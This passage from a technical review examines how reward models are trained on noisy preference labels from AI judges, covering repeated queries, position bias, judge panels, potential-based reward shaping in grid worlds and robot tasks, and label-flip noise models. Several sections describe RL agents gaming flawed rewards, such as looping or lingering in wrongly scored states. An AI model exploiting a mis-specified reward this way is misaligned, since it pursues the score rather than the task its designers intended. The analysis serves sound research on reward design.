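Repeated runs help more slowly when some questions are less stable than others, as Yagubyan's data show. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6 per cent of the time. If that chance were the same for every question, the majority of three runs would match it about 95 per cent of the time. Three runs reached only about 90 per cent, and reaching 95 took eleven. On the 15 less stable questions, reaching 90 per cent took 15 runs, and even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95. Yagubyan counts the mismatches as "incorrect" outcomes, but the reference is the judge's own majority, so these figures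 measure how soon the verdict settles, not whether it is right.

Majority voting also discards the margin. A three-to-two vote gets the same label of 1 as a five-to-zero vote, so the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, even though the evidence is weak. A soft label would record the three-to-two vote as 0.6. Over many similar pairs, majority labels make the reward model more confident than the judge. If the judge picks the better state 60 per cent of the time, soft labels produce a reward gap of 0.41, however often the engineer repeats the query. Majority labels produce a gap of 0.77 with five queries and 1.12 with eleven. The larger gap is useful if one option is truly better and the judge's errors are random, but it is a distortion if the options are nearly equal or people would disagree about them.

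The closest direct comparison of soft and plain labels comes from mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) concerns networks that score the individual steps of a solution. To label a step, the researchers had a model finish the solution eight times from that point and estimated from the outcomes whether the step was correct. Soft and plain labels performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but plain labels did much better after a consensus filter had cut the data from 3 million to 1.5 million examples. The researchers attribute this to the crude estimates that eight samples give and to the many correct steps that received soft labels below 1. The result is a reason to be careful with small samples, but it doesn't apply directly to preferences, because a step in a proof is either right or wrong, and the share of successful completions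 depends on how hard the rest of the problem is.

A stricter option is to keep only the labels that stay the same when the judge is asked again. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a judge of images and text on its own verdicts, and keeps an example only if the judge picked the intended answer in both orders. This removes close pairs from the training data, so the judge learns nothing about them.

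### Repeated queries in grid worlds and robot control

Lin and colleagues tested how many queries a poor judge needs by making artificial labels for MultiLock. They took between one and ten copies of the correct labels and added random errors to each copy until it reached a chosen accuracy between 60 and 90 per cent. They then trained a score network on the copies and agents on the changes in score, with three training runs per setting. More copies gave better agents throughout. When the labels were highly consistent, two copies could be enough. When the labels were only 60 per cent correct, the agents' average return was 0 with one copy and close to the optimum with ten.

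That last result is better than voting alone would explain. With ten votes at 60 per cent accuracy, the right label leads on 63 per cent of the pairs, the wrong label leads on 17 per cent, and 20 per cent are tied. Much of the remaining improvement must have come from training the network on thousands of pairs together.

The errors in this experiment were independent by construction, which is the most favourable case for averaging. Each copy had mistakes in different places, so averaging the copies corrected them. A language model that gets the effect of a locked door wrong will probably get it wrong again on the next query. The experiment therefore shows that ten queries are enough for a judge with 60 per cent accuracy and random errors, but it gives no reason to think that an actual judge with that accuracy makes random errors.

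The test with a real judge used Mixtral, whose rankings were the most inconsistent of the four models. Lin and colleagues queried it five times about each of 1,000 to 2,200 pairs in each of four environments, and trained agents from five random starting points. When the labels came from five queries and the reward was the change in score, agents learned fastest and reached the highest returns in all four environments. The improvement was greatest in the grid world with one locked door, where agents trained on single replies from Mixtral failed to learn the task.

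Repeating a query can help only if the replies differ, so some of Mixtral's errors must have been random. It is unclear how many, because Lin and colleagues report learning curves for these agents but not the accuracy of the averaged labels. A fairer test would also have compared five queries per pair with single queries on about five times as many pairs. Both use about the same number of queries, and since one reply pushes the learned scores in the same direction on average as five, the wider sample could have done as well or better. Stronger judges have less to gain from averaging. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models such as GPT-4 ranked the states in these simple environments too well to leave much room for improvement.

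### Swapped orders and sampled reasoning

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two ways to get soft labels without repetition: asking the judge for a numerical preference score, and reading the probabilities it assigns to the tokens for each verdict. Lee, Phatale and colleagues had already used the second method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), when training models to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. Their judge, Google's PaLM 2, first wrote out its reasoning about the two summaries. They then took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as its next token and rescaled them to sum to one. They did this with the summaries in both orders and averaged the two results.

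Averaging over both orders of the answers removes position bias, which repeating the query in a single order would not. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders on 18 per cent of pairs, and 94 per cent of the time that was the first position. The smallest did so on 56 per cent of pairs, almost always choosing the second. Suppose a judge with no view about the content gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever answer comes first. For the answer shown first, a hundred queries in that order will average 0.8, while one query in each order will average 0.5, which is the right label for this judge. Swapping works because the engineer knows how to reverse the position bias, but no rearrangement of the prompt reverses a preference for longer answers.

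Lee and colleagues also tried averaging over several chains of reasoning, a technique called self-consistency, but it made the labels worse. With one chain per order at temperature 0, the judge agreed with human preferences on 78.0 per cent of the summary pairs. With sixteen chains per order, agreement was 76.2 per cent at temperature 0.3 and fell steadily to 72.8 per cent at temperature 1. Results with four chains were within 0.4 points of those with sixteen, so further samples would not have helped.

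Their tentative explanation is that a higher temperature produces worse reasoning. In one of their examples, the judge compared two summaries about a man who wants his adoption fee back because his kittens came with a parasite. At temperature 1, the judge preferred the shorter summary and said it mentioned the diagnosis, but only the longer one did. However, the experiment changes both the temperature and the number of chains. It compares one chain at temperature 0 with many chains at higher temperatures, and doesn't test a single chain at a higher temperature. Averaging may therefore have offset part of the harm from the higher temperature.

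*Rating Roulette* (2025) makes the missing comparison with later judges. The majority of three sampled runs agreed with human judgements more often than a single sampled run would on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it agreed more often than the best of the three. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. One possible reason is that newer judges write much longer reasoning, which may get worse when the model always picks the most probable next word. Averaging several samples therefore seems more accurate than taking one sample at the same temperature, but whether it is more accurate than using temperature 0 depends on the judge.

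Written reasoning also affects what the token probabilities mean. Once a chain of reasoning has concluded that the second summary is better, the token "2" is nearly certain, however close the decision was. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that reasoning sharpens the judge's distribution over verdicts in this way and that this can do harm. It recommends using the mean of the distribution instead of the most probable verdict. Sampling several chains is the only one of these methods that shows when another chain would have reached a different verdict. The agreement figures don't measure this benefit, but it matters to an engineer who wants both written reasoning and soft labels that reflect the judge's uncertainty.

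Small changes in how often labels agree with humans may affect the final model. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers on labels that agreed with humans 76.1 and 78.0 per cent of the time, a difference about as large as the loss from sampling at temperature 0.3. Human raters preferred the second model's summaries 59 per cent of the time. But the comparison covered only two models. The reward model trained on the lower-agreement labels was also more accurate than the other (77.9 against 74.2 per cent), so agreement with humans is a rough guide to how useful the labels will be.

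### The price of repetition

Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label cost 6 US cents, including both orders, and a human label 67 cents. Sixteen chains in each order would then have cost about 91 cents if the provider charged for the prompt every time, which is more than the human label. Prices have since fallen so far that cost is no longer the deciding factor. At the rate behind the estimate by Feng and colleagues, 32 queries to a cheap model cost about one cent.

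The number of passes through the model still matters for large datasets and expensive judges. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reads preferences from a judge's internal activity using two passes per pair, one in each order. Plain averaging over the two orders also takes two passes, and both methods use less compute than sampling five answers.

The best way to allocate queries depends on their purpose. Yagubyan recommends 10 to 20 runs for published comparisons between models, and 50 for close calls with high stakes. When training a reward model, following that advice would use most of the queries on the least informative pairs. If a judge prefers A with probability 0.55, more than a hundred queries may be needed to establish which response it prefers, and the resulting soft label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.2. The reward model would probably learn more from queries about new pairs.

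### Panels of judges

An engineer can also put the same question to several models and take a majority vote. Models from different companies may make different mistakes, so their errors may be closer to independent than those in repeated replies from one model. If the errors were independent, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 would apply, and the majority vote of a large enough panel of judges, each better than chance, would almost always be right.

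How far short a panel falls depends on the correlation between its members' errors. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives the variance of the panel's averaged error as

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\big[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\,\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of judges, $\varepsilon$ the error rate of each, and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Independent errors would leave only $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/K$, so the panel is worth $K/[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\,]$ independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. With that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth no more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

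In practice, a panel of judges is often barely more accurate than one good judge. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible three-member panels from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61 per cent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and debate between models never did better than the strongest debater alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports little or no improvement over the best member of a nine-judge panel, and almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, the majority of eight judges matched the human label 48 and 50 per cent of the time in the two versions of the task, with ties allowed. A single small model, Qwen3-8B, did better in both after training on human preferences. The eight judges evidently shared a standard that differed from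 the human one, so voting could not correct the error.

Panels do better when each judge assesses something different. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judges rate the same answers, each for one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. They compared the ratings with target preferences from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor. The plain mean of the ten ratings explained 50 per cent of the variance in those preferences, against 35 per cent for the best single judge, which was a weak baseline because it rated only one quality. A small neural network that learned how to combine the ratings explained 58 per cent. When the researchers distorted some judges' scales, the share explained by the plain mean fell by up to 40 per cent, while the learned combinations stayed fairly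 stable. A consistent bias in any judge can therefore distort the average, and learning to correct for it requires some trusted preferences.

Developers already use panels to label training data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has ten reward models vote on each pair and uses the share of votes as a soft label. Lin and colleagues' confidence is calculated the same way, but from repeated answers instead of different models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined the verdicts of several language models to label pairs for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for the panel, although the panel scored higher on two benchmarks of objective correctness. People guided the selection of the data, so the improvement can't be credited to averaging alone.

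Extra judges may change labels very little when the labels follow explicit criteria. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used one model to annotate 2,400 answers to legal questions for properties such as faithfulness and completeness, then derived preferences from the annotations by fixed rules. Adding annotations from three more models left 91.7 per cent of the preferences unchanged and reversed 1.2 per cent. Most of the rest presumably became ties.

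*Codifying the Judge* (2026) makes extra votes almost free by having a language model write 80 small programs to judge the pairs. Labelling 20,000 pairs this way cost about a fiftieth of what it would have cost with GPT-4. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored roughly 4 points higher on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, than those trained on GPT-4's labels. An ordinary program always returns the same verdict for the same pair, so there is no run-to-run inconsistency to average away, and any remaining errors are systematic.

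## Rewarding changes in score so that wrong labels do less harm

Averaging cannot remove a mistake that the judge repeats every time. Some researchers therefore accept that the learned scores will contain errors. To limit the harm, they reward the agent with the change in score from one state to the next (the difference reward) instead of the score of each state it enters (the direct reward).

Suppose an agent can be in three places: the start, a corner and the target. On each move it can stay where it is or go to either of the others. The right scores would be 0 for the start and the corner and 1 for the target, but wrong labels have given the corner a score of 2. The table compares four plans of ten moves each. The last two columns add a task reward of 5 the first time the agent reaches the target.

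| Plan | Direct | Difference | Direct, with task reward | Difference, with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner and stay | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Go to the target and stay | 10 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| Spend nine moves in the corner, then go to the target | 19 | 1 | 24 | 6 |
| Go round corner, target and start three times, then stay | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5 |

With the direct reward, the agent receives 2 for every move it spends in the corner. Adding the task reward doesn't fix this, because the best plan is then to wait in the corner for nine moves and go to the target on the last. With the difference reward, the agent receives 2 only when it enters the corner, and it loses that 2 by the time it returns to the start. The changes around the loop are +2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop.

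Without a task reward, the wrong score still makes ending in the corner the best plan, because the difference rewards of an episode add up to the last score minus the first. But the error now adds at most 2 to the total reward, however long the episode lasts, whereas under the direct reward it adds more with every move. A task reward of 5 is therefore enough to outweigh the error.

### Potential-based shaping

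Researchers encountered this problem long before language models were used as judges. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of −1, and a move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then give a total reward of 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If moving back also subtracts 3, the total is −2.

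Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this repair. It needs a potential, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. The reward model's score can serve as one. Let $\Phi_t$ be the potential of the state the agent is in after $t$ moves. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number of at most 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. The designer adds this term to the task reward on each move:

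$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t.$$

Over an episode of $T$ moves, the discounted sum of these terms is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\gamma^2\Phi_2 - \gamma\Phi_1) + \dots + (\gamma^T\Phi_T - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi_{T-1}) = \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0.$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode, only $-\Phi_0$ remains. The agent does not choose where it starts, so the shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which ones are best, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

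Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that in an episode that never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. They compare potential-based shaping to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends.

In the three-place example, where $\gamma$ is 1, setting the last potential to zero turns the final column into 0, 5, 5 and 5, which are exactly the task rewards. Without that zero, the agent would prefer to finish at the target instead of the start after collecting its 5, although the task gives it no reason to. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that the last potential should also be zero when a time limit cuts the episode short.

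The proof does not depend on whether the potential is right. A judge could rank every pair of states backwards and the best policies would still be the same, so the method looks attractive for unreliable labels. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, apart from rescaling the whole reward.

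### A difference reward with no task reward beneath it

Lin and colleagues call their reward potential-based, but they leave out the discount on the next score and don't add the result to a task reward. The second difference is more serious, because the proof only shows that shaping preserves the best policies of the reward it is added to. If that reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good. If Lin and colleagues had kept the discount, an agent in an endless episode would have earned the same total whatever it did, so it could have learned only from the step penalty.

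The missing discount is therefore what gives their reward its content. Lin and colleagues do not work out what that content is, and the following derivation is not theirs. Let $s_t$ be the score of the state after $t$ moves. The difference reward splits into two parts:

$$s_{t+1} - s_t = \big(\gamma s_{t+1} - s_t\big) + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t+1}.$$

The first part is a potential-based term, and over an endless episode its discounted sum is $-s_0$. The second part is the direct reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Adding up over the episode gives

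$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (s_{t+1}-s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t s_{t+1} \;-\; s_0.$$

With the discount of 0.99 that Lin and colleagues used, the return from the difference reward is 1 per cent of the return from the direct reward, minus a constant. The two rewards therefore have exactly the same best policies over an endless episode, and an agent that would sit in the wrongly scored corner under the direct reward would also sit there under the difference reward. Any advantage of the difference reward must come from episodes that end, from the scale of the rewards, or from easier learning.

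The two rewards have very different effects in the grid worlds because reaching the target ends the episode. Suppose the state beside the target scores 1.5 and the target scores 2, which is the right order. Under the direct reward, an agent that stays beside the target can collect up to $1.5/(1-0.99) = 150$, while one that enters it collects only 2. The agent therefore has a strong reason not to finish, even though every label was correct. Under the difference reward, staying earns 0 and entering earns 0.5. Stopping the sum after $T$ moves leaves an extra $\gamma^T s_T$ on the right-hand side, which equals what the agent would have earned by staying in its last state forever, so it loses nothing by finishing in a high-scored state.

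A step penalty can fix the direct reward, but in this example it has to be about 1.5 per step. The right size depends on where zero is set on the score scale, which the labels don't determine. The difference reward is the same wherever zero is set.

Learning may also be easier with the difference reward, because a good move raises it immediately. The direct reward spreads the benefit of the same move over all the later steps, and the learning algorithm has to detect that benefit in a sum about a hundred times as large.

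Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a similar mismatch in *World Potential Model*. Their reward contains the proper discount $\gamma$, but they add up future rewards with a smaller one, so the potentials along the way no longer cancel. They point out that this loses the guarantee that the best policies stay the same. But it makes the agent's credit for a move depend on the progress that follows. They trained three small language models to carry out household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations, where the task reward depended only on success or failure. Adding the potentials raised the success rate in all six combinations of model and simulation, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

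The judge in that experiment, Qwen3-VL-32B, matched the agent's situation to one of a list of milestones taken from an expert's successful run of the task. In a separate test, it chose the right milestone 87 per cent of the time in one simulation and 70 per cent in the other. The gains therefore come from a fairly accurate judge with help from an expert, on top of a correct task reward, which Lin and colleagues did not have.

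### One query per pair in grid worlds and robot control

Lin and colleagues compared the two rewards in six environments, using labels from one query per pair. Three were grid worlds with zero, one and two locked doors. The other three were robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching a point with a jointed arm, and making a one-legged robot hop forward. They labelled between 2,500 and 6,000 pairs in each grid world and 1,000 in each robot task, and trained five agents with each reward. For comparison, they also used a hand-written reward and, in the grid worlds, a reward learned from correct rankings.

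The reward models for the grid worlds differed greatly in accuracy.

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly by its reward model: no locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 77% | 55% | 66% |
| Mixtral | 89% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With GPT-4, Llama-3 70B or the correct rankings, agents trained on the difference reward learned fastest and reached the highest final returns. In the two worlds with locked doors, they did at least as well as agents trained on the hand-written reward, which is given only for reaching the target. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, agents failed to learn these two worlds under either reward. The reward models used in those failures ranked between 55 and 74 per cent of pairs correctly, while those used in the successes in the same worlds ranked at least 96 per cent correctly. None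 fell in between, so the experiment doesn't show how much error the difference reward can tolerate.

The difference reward helped most where the labels were already good, as one would expect if its advantage lies in episodes that end and in easier learning. Resistance to wrong labels would have shown up with the weak judges, but it appeared there only after Lin and colleagues repeated their queries, which let split votes bring the scores of doubtful pairs closer together.

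The robot tasks gave mixed results. With the stronger judges, the difference reward matched or slightly outperformed the direct reward, most visibly for the hopping robot, though Lin and colleagues call the changes in MuJoCo insignificant. With Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, the direct reward did better. Lin and colleagues blame their prompt, which asked the judge to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states, and suspect that the weaker judges favoured moving faster over moving forward. The form of the reward may also have contributed, because a robot that keeps hopping at a good steady speed gets no reward from step to step under the difference reward but keeps getting one under the direct reward.

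Both rewards still needed some protection against agents that exploit them. Lin and colleagues say that the difference reward makes step penalties unnecessary, but they applied one to both rewards in every environment except the reaching task, which has a penalty on force instead. They tested different sizes of step penalty in the world with one locked door, using three agents per setting. The learning curves for different penalties stayed close together under the difference reward, but many of the penalties prevented agents from learning the task at all under the direct reward. Replacing the penalty with a discount of 0.99 per step also worked well for the difference reward, while the direct reward needed further tuning.

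These agents learned from correct rankings, so the test doesn't measure the effect of wrong labels. It is good evidence that the choice of penalty matters less with the difference reward. This is useful in practice because an engineer with a new task and no correct reward to tune against can't easily tell which penalty is right.

### VLM-PBRS: adding the potential to a real task reward

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, note that the reward used by Lin and colleagues can lead to sub-optimal policies because it departs from the potential-based shaping form. Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, keeps the discount and adds the shaping to a task reward. Its judge is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, so nobody has to describe the robot's state in words.

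They tested it on seven tasks for a simulated robot arm. Four come from Meta-World, a collection of table-top tasks, and three from Franka Kitchen, a more cluttered scene. The task reward is 1 for every step in which the object is where it should be (for example, a door is open) and 0 otherwise. As in the grid worlds, this reward gives an untrained agent almost no guidance. The judges were small open models, Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for Franka Kitchen. Each runs on a single graphics processor.

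The agent first explores without guidance. Then, every 4,000 steps, the judge compares 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience and labels which image better achieves the goal, or labels the two as equal. The reward model then trains on the enlarged set of labels, and the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience. A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels. The potential changes throughout the run, but Devlin and Kudenko had already proved that the guarantee still holds when it does.

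The potential is the reward model's score mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9, except in terminal states, where it is 0. If reaching the goal ended an episode, the agent would lose its whole potential at that moment. The ceiling of 0.9 keeps that loss smaller than the task reward of 1.

Müller and Kudenko compared four rewards, running each five times: the task reward alone, a detailed reward written by people with access to the exact positions of the objects, VLM-PBRS, and RL-VLM-F. RL-VLM-F is an earlier method that gives the agent the learned score directly as its reward, and they added the task reward to it for a fair comparison. VLM-PBRS learned faster than the task reward alone on five tasks where the judge's labels were better than chance. It also beat the human-written reward at pressing a button. Learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen than in Meta-World.

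RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on two of the five tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, but interfered with learning on the other three. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to wrong labels that reward the wrong behaviour. But the best policy may not have changed. Their list of settings suggests that the learned score lies between 0 and 1 per step, while an agent at the goal receives 1 plus the score there, so a wrong score could never give more reward per step than the goal. It is more likely that some agents found a good enough score early and stopped exploring. A potential avoids this because it gives no further reward once the agent stands still.

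### How accurate the labels were

To measure the accuracy of the labels, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from runs by expert policies and had the judge compare every pair in both orders. They computed the right answers from the distance between the object and its goal position, and broke ties using the distance between the gripper and the object.

| Task | Judge | Chose first image | Chose second image | No preference | Accuracy |
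|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | Ovis2 | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Open window | Ovis2 | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Open drawer | Ovis2 | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Open door | Ovis2 | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Open microwave | Qwen3-VL | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 75.3% |
| Turn on burner | Qwen3-VL | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 70.2% |
| Switch on light | Qwen3-VL | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 60.4% |

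The accuracy excludes labels of no preference. A judge that always chose the second image would score 49.5 per cent, because the 100 comparisons of an image with itself have no right choice. Ovis2 came close to doing this, choosing the second image at least 80 per cent of the time on every Meta-World task. Each pair appeared in both orders, so it should have chosen the second image half the time.

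Order bias hides a better signal than the labels' 59.4 per cent accuracy suggests, which helps explain how they could outdo a reward written by people. When the judge picks the second image in both orders, one of its two answers is right, so the pair always counts as half right. In the button task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 1,906 times, so at most 1,906 of the 4,950 pairs kept the same winner after the images were swapped. At least 76 per cent of those winners must have been right for the overall accuracy to reach 59.4 per cent. In the window task, at most 639 pairs kept their winner, and at least 91 per cent of those winners were right.

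VLM-PBRS draws the two images in random order, so a preference for the second image pushes the scores up and down equally often. The minority of labels that depend on the images' content then determine which state scores higher. Müller and Kudenko give a related reason why a loss designed for noisy labels worked no better than the usual one. The number of labels per batch also mattered little, though five gave poorer results than 10, 20 or 40, which were about equally good.

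On the drawer and door tasks, the labels were no better than chance. For the drawer, by the same calculation, the winners that stayed the same after a swap were wrong more often than right. VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the task reward alone on both tasks and never fell below it, but it did much worse than the human-written reward.

The accuracies in the table come from experts' images, which cover the whole task. A beginner's images mostly show an arm moving near an untouched object, so the labels in training may have been less accurate.

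### Labels that are wrong on purpose

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the judge with a program that gave the right answer with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent. They used the door task, with 20 runs per setting. Agents learned faster as accuracy rose, with clear gains starting at 60 per cent. Below 50 per cent, the potential tends to rise as the agent moves away from its goal, and agents learned more slowly at first than with the task reward alone. They still learned the task eventually, even when every label was wrong.

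This is the most direct evidence that a correct task reward can overcome bad labels. With a reward model trained only on reversed labels, the agent would learn to keep the door shut.

Over the whole of training, agents did better with shaping than with the task reward alone at every label accuracy, including zero. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping makes exploration more efficient even when it points the agent the wrong way. The discount may be one reason, because an agent that stays in a state with a potential of 0.5 loses 0.005 on every step, which pushes it to try something else regardless of the labels. A difference in memory also complicates the comparison, since agents with only the task reward stored up to a million steps of experience and those with VLM-PBRS stored 200,000.

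Part of the improvement over the task reward alone therefore doesn't come from the judge's knowledge. The runs at 50 per cent accuracy, where the labels are random, are a better baseline. Compared with those runs, labels that are right 60 per cent of the time still speed up learning, but the slight gains on the drawer and door tasks may not come from the labels.

### What the guarantee leaves out

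The proof by Ng and colleagues compares finished policies and puts no limit on how long an agent takes to find a good one. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that, for these algorithms, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. This is why the potential matters so much early in learning. If it is wrong, the agent starts with bad estimates and can correct them only by trying the actions that those estimates make look poor.

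Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents learned quickly when their value estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when the estimates started at 1 or −1.

The discount can also make the reward for progress negative. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a move that raises the potential from 0.800 to 0.805 gets a reward of $0.99 \times 0.805 - 0.800$, or about −0.003. The reward is positive only when the potential rises by more than about 1 per cent. The undiscounted difference reward of Lin and colleagues would be 0.005 for the same move. Their reward always has the right sign when the scores are in the right order, but it gives up the guarantee.

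Jeon, Heim and colleagues observe in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most reports of potential-based shaping speeding up learning come from grid worlds and other low-dimensional systems. The robot arms in VLM-PBRS are harder, but its evidence comes from seven simulated tasks, most with five runs per method.

The guarantee also depends on the task reward being correct. A sensor can detect whether a door is open, and a program can check whether an agent has reached a square. Most chatbot answers can't be checked this way, so the reward model's score for the finished answer is usually the whole task reward. If that score is wrong, there is no correct task reward for shaping to preserve, so developers have to address the errors while training the reward model.

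## Training reward models on labels known to be noisy

Some researchers accept the noisy labels and change how the reward model learns from them. They assume that a certain share of the labels is wrong, describe how the errors arise, and choose a loss that accounts for the errors or a filter that removes the wrong labels. This approach doesn't require knowing the correct reward for the task, so it suits chatbots. Its weakness is that the description of the errors has to be roughly right.

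### Random flips

The simplest description is that mistakes hit every pair with the same probability. Suppose annotators would prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $p$, and some fault then reverses each label with probability $e$. A label in favour of $a$ can arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred $a$ and the label survived, or the annotator preferred $b$ and the fault reversed the label. The recorded preference for $a$ is therefore

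$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

If $e$ is below one half, $1-2e$ is positive, so $q$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$, and most labels still favour the answer that most annotators prefer. At $e = 0.5$ each label is equally likely to favour either answer, and above that most labels favour the answer that fewer annotators prefer.

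Randomly flipped labels shrink the gap between two responses' scores long before they reverse the order. Suppose one response is preferred with probability $p = 0.9$. With clean labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest at a gap of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, the recorded probability falls to $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74$, and the gap falls to $\log(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05.

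| Share of labels reversed | Recorded preference when $p = 0.9$ | Score gap | Noisy labels worth one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 16 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 68 |

An engineer who knows $e$ can solve the equation for $p$, but dividing by $1-2e$ magnifies any sampling error in $q$. The last column gives the number of noisy labels needed to estimate $p$ as precisely as one clean label would. At 40 per cent noise, the order can still be recovered in principle, but this takes far more data.

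The result also covers only pairs that someone has compared directly. Flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, so adding up gaps to rank answers that were never compared can give the wrong order. Suppose annotators prefer C to A 99 per cent of the time, C to D 90 per cent and D to B 90 per cent, and nobody compares A with B. With clean labels, A's reward is 4.60 below C's and B's is 4.39 below, so B ranks above A. With a fifth of the labels reversed, A's is 1.35 below C's and B's is 2.09 below, so A ranks above B. Preference data for chatbots are sparse in this way, because annotators usually compare an answer with only one or a few others.

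### Noise that depends on the pair

An average error rate of 20 per cent can hide large differences between pairs. If the judge is always wrong about the same fifth of them, $e$ equals 1 on that fifth, and further labels help no more on those pairs than repeated queries do.

Unequal error rates distort the learned rewards even when every rate is below one half. If a pair has $p = 0.95$ and 30 per cent of its labels are reversed, the recorded preference is 0.68 and the reward gap is 0.75. A pair with $p = 0.8$ and only 5 per cent of its labels reversed gets a gap of 1.21. The reward model therefore learns a larger gap for the weaker preference.

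Mistakes can also run mainly in one direction. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a label for $a$ turns into a label for $b$, and $\nu$ the chance of the opposite. The recorded preference becomes

$$q = (1-\mu-\nu)\,p + \nu.$$

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer $a$ to a longer answer $b$, but a bias towards length flips 30 per cent of the labels for $a$, while only 5 per cent of the labels for $b$ are flipped. Then the share of labels favouring $a$ is $q = 0.65 \times 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.44$, so the longer answer gets most of the labels even though both error rates are well below one half.

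A bug corrupted some of the scores in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of answers scored by a language model. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release, and that correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Treating these errors as random flips would have been wrong because they had a fixed cause.

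### How much noise reward models tolerate

Researchers measure how well reward models tolerate noisy labels by reversing some of a dataset's labels on purpose and training on the result. The best-documented tests reverse human labels at random, so their results apply to a language model's labels only to the extent that the model's errors are random too.

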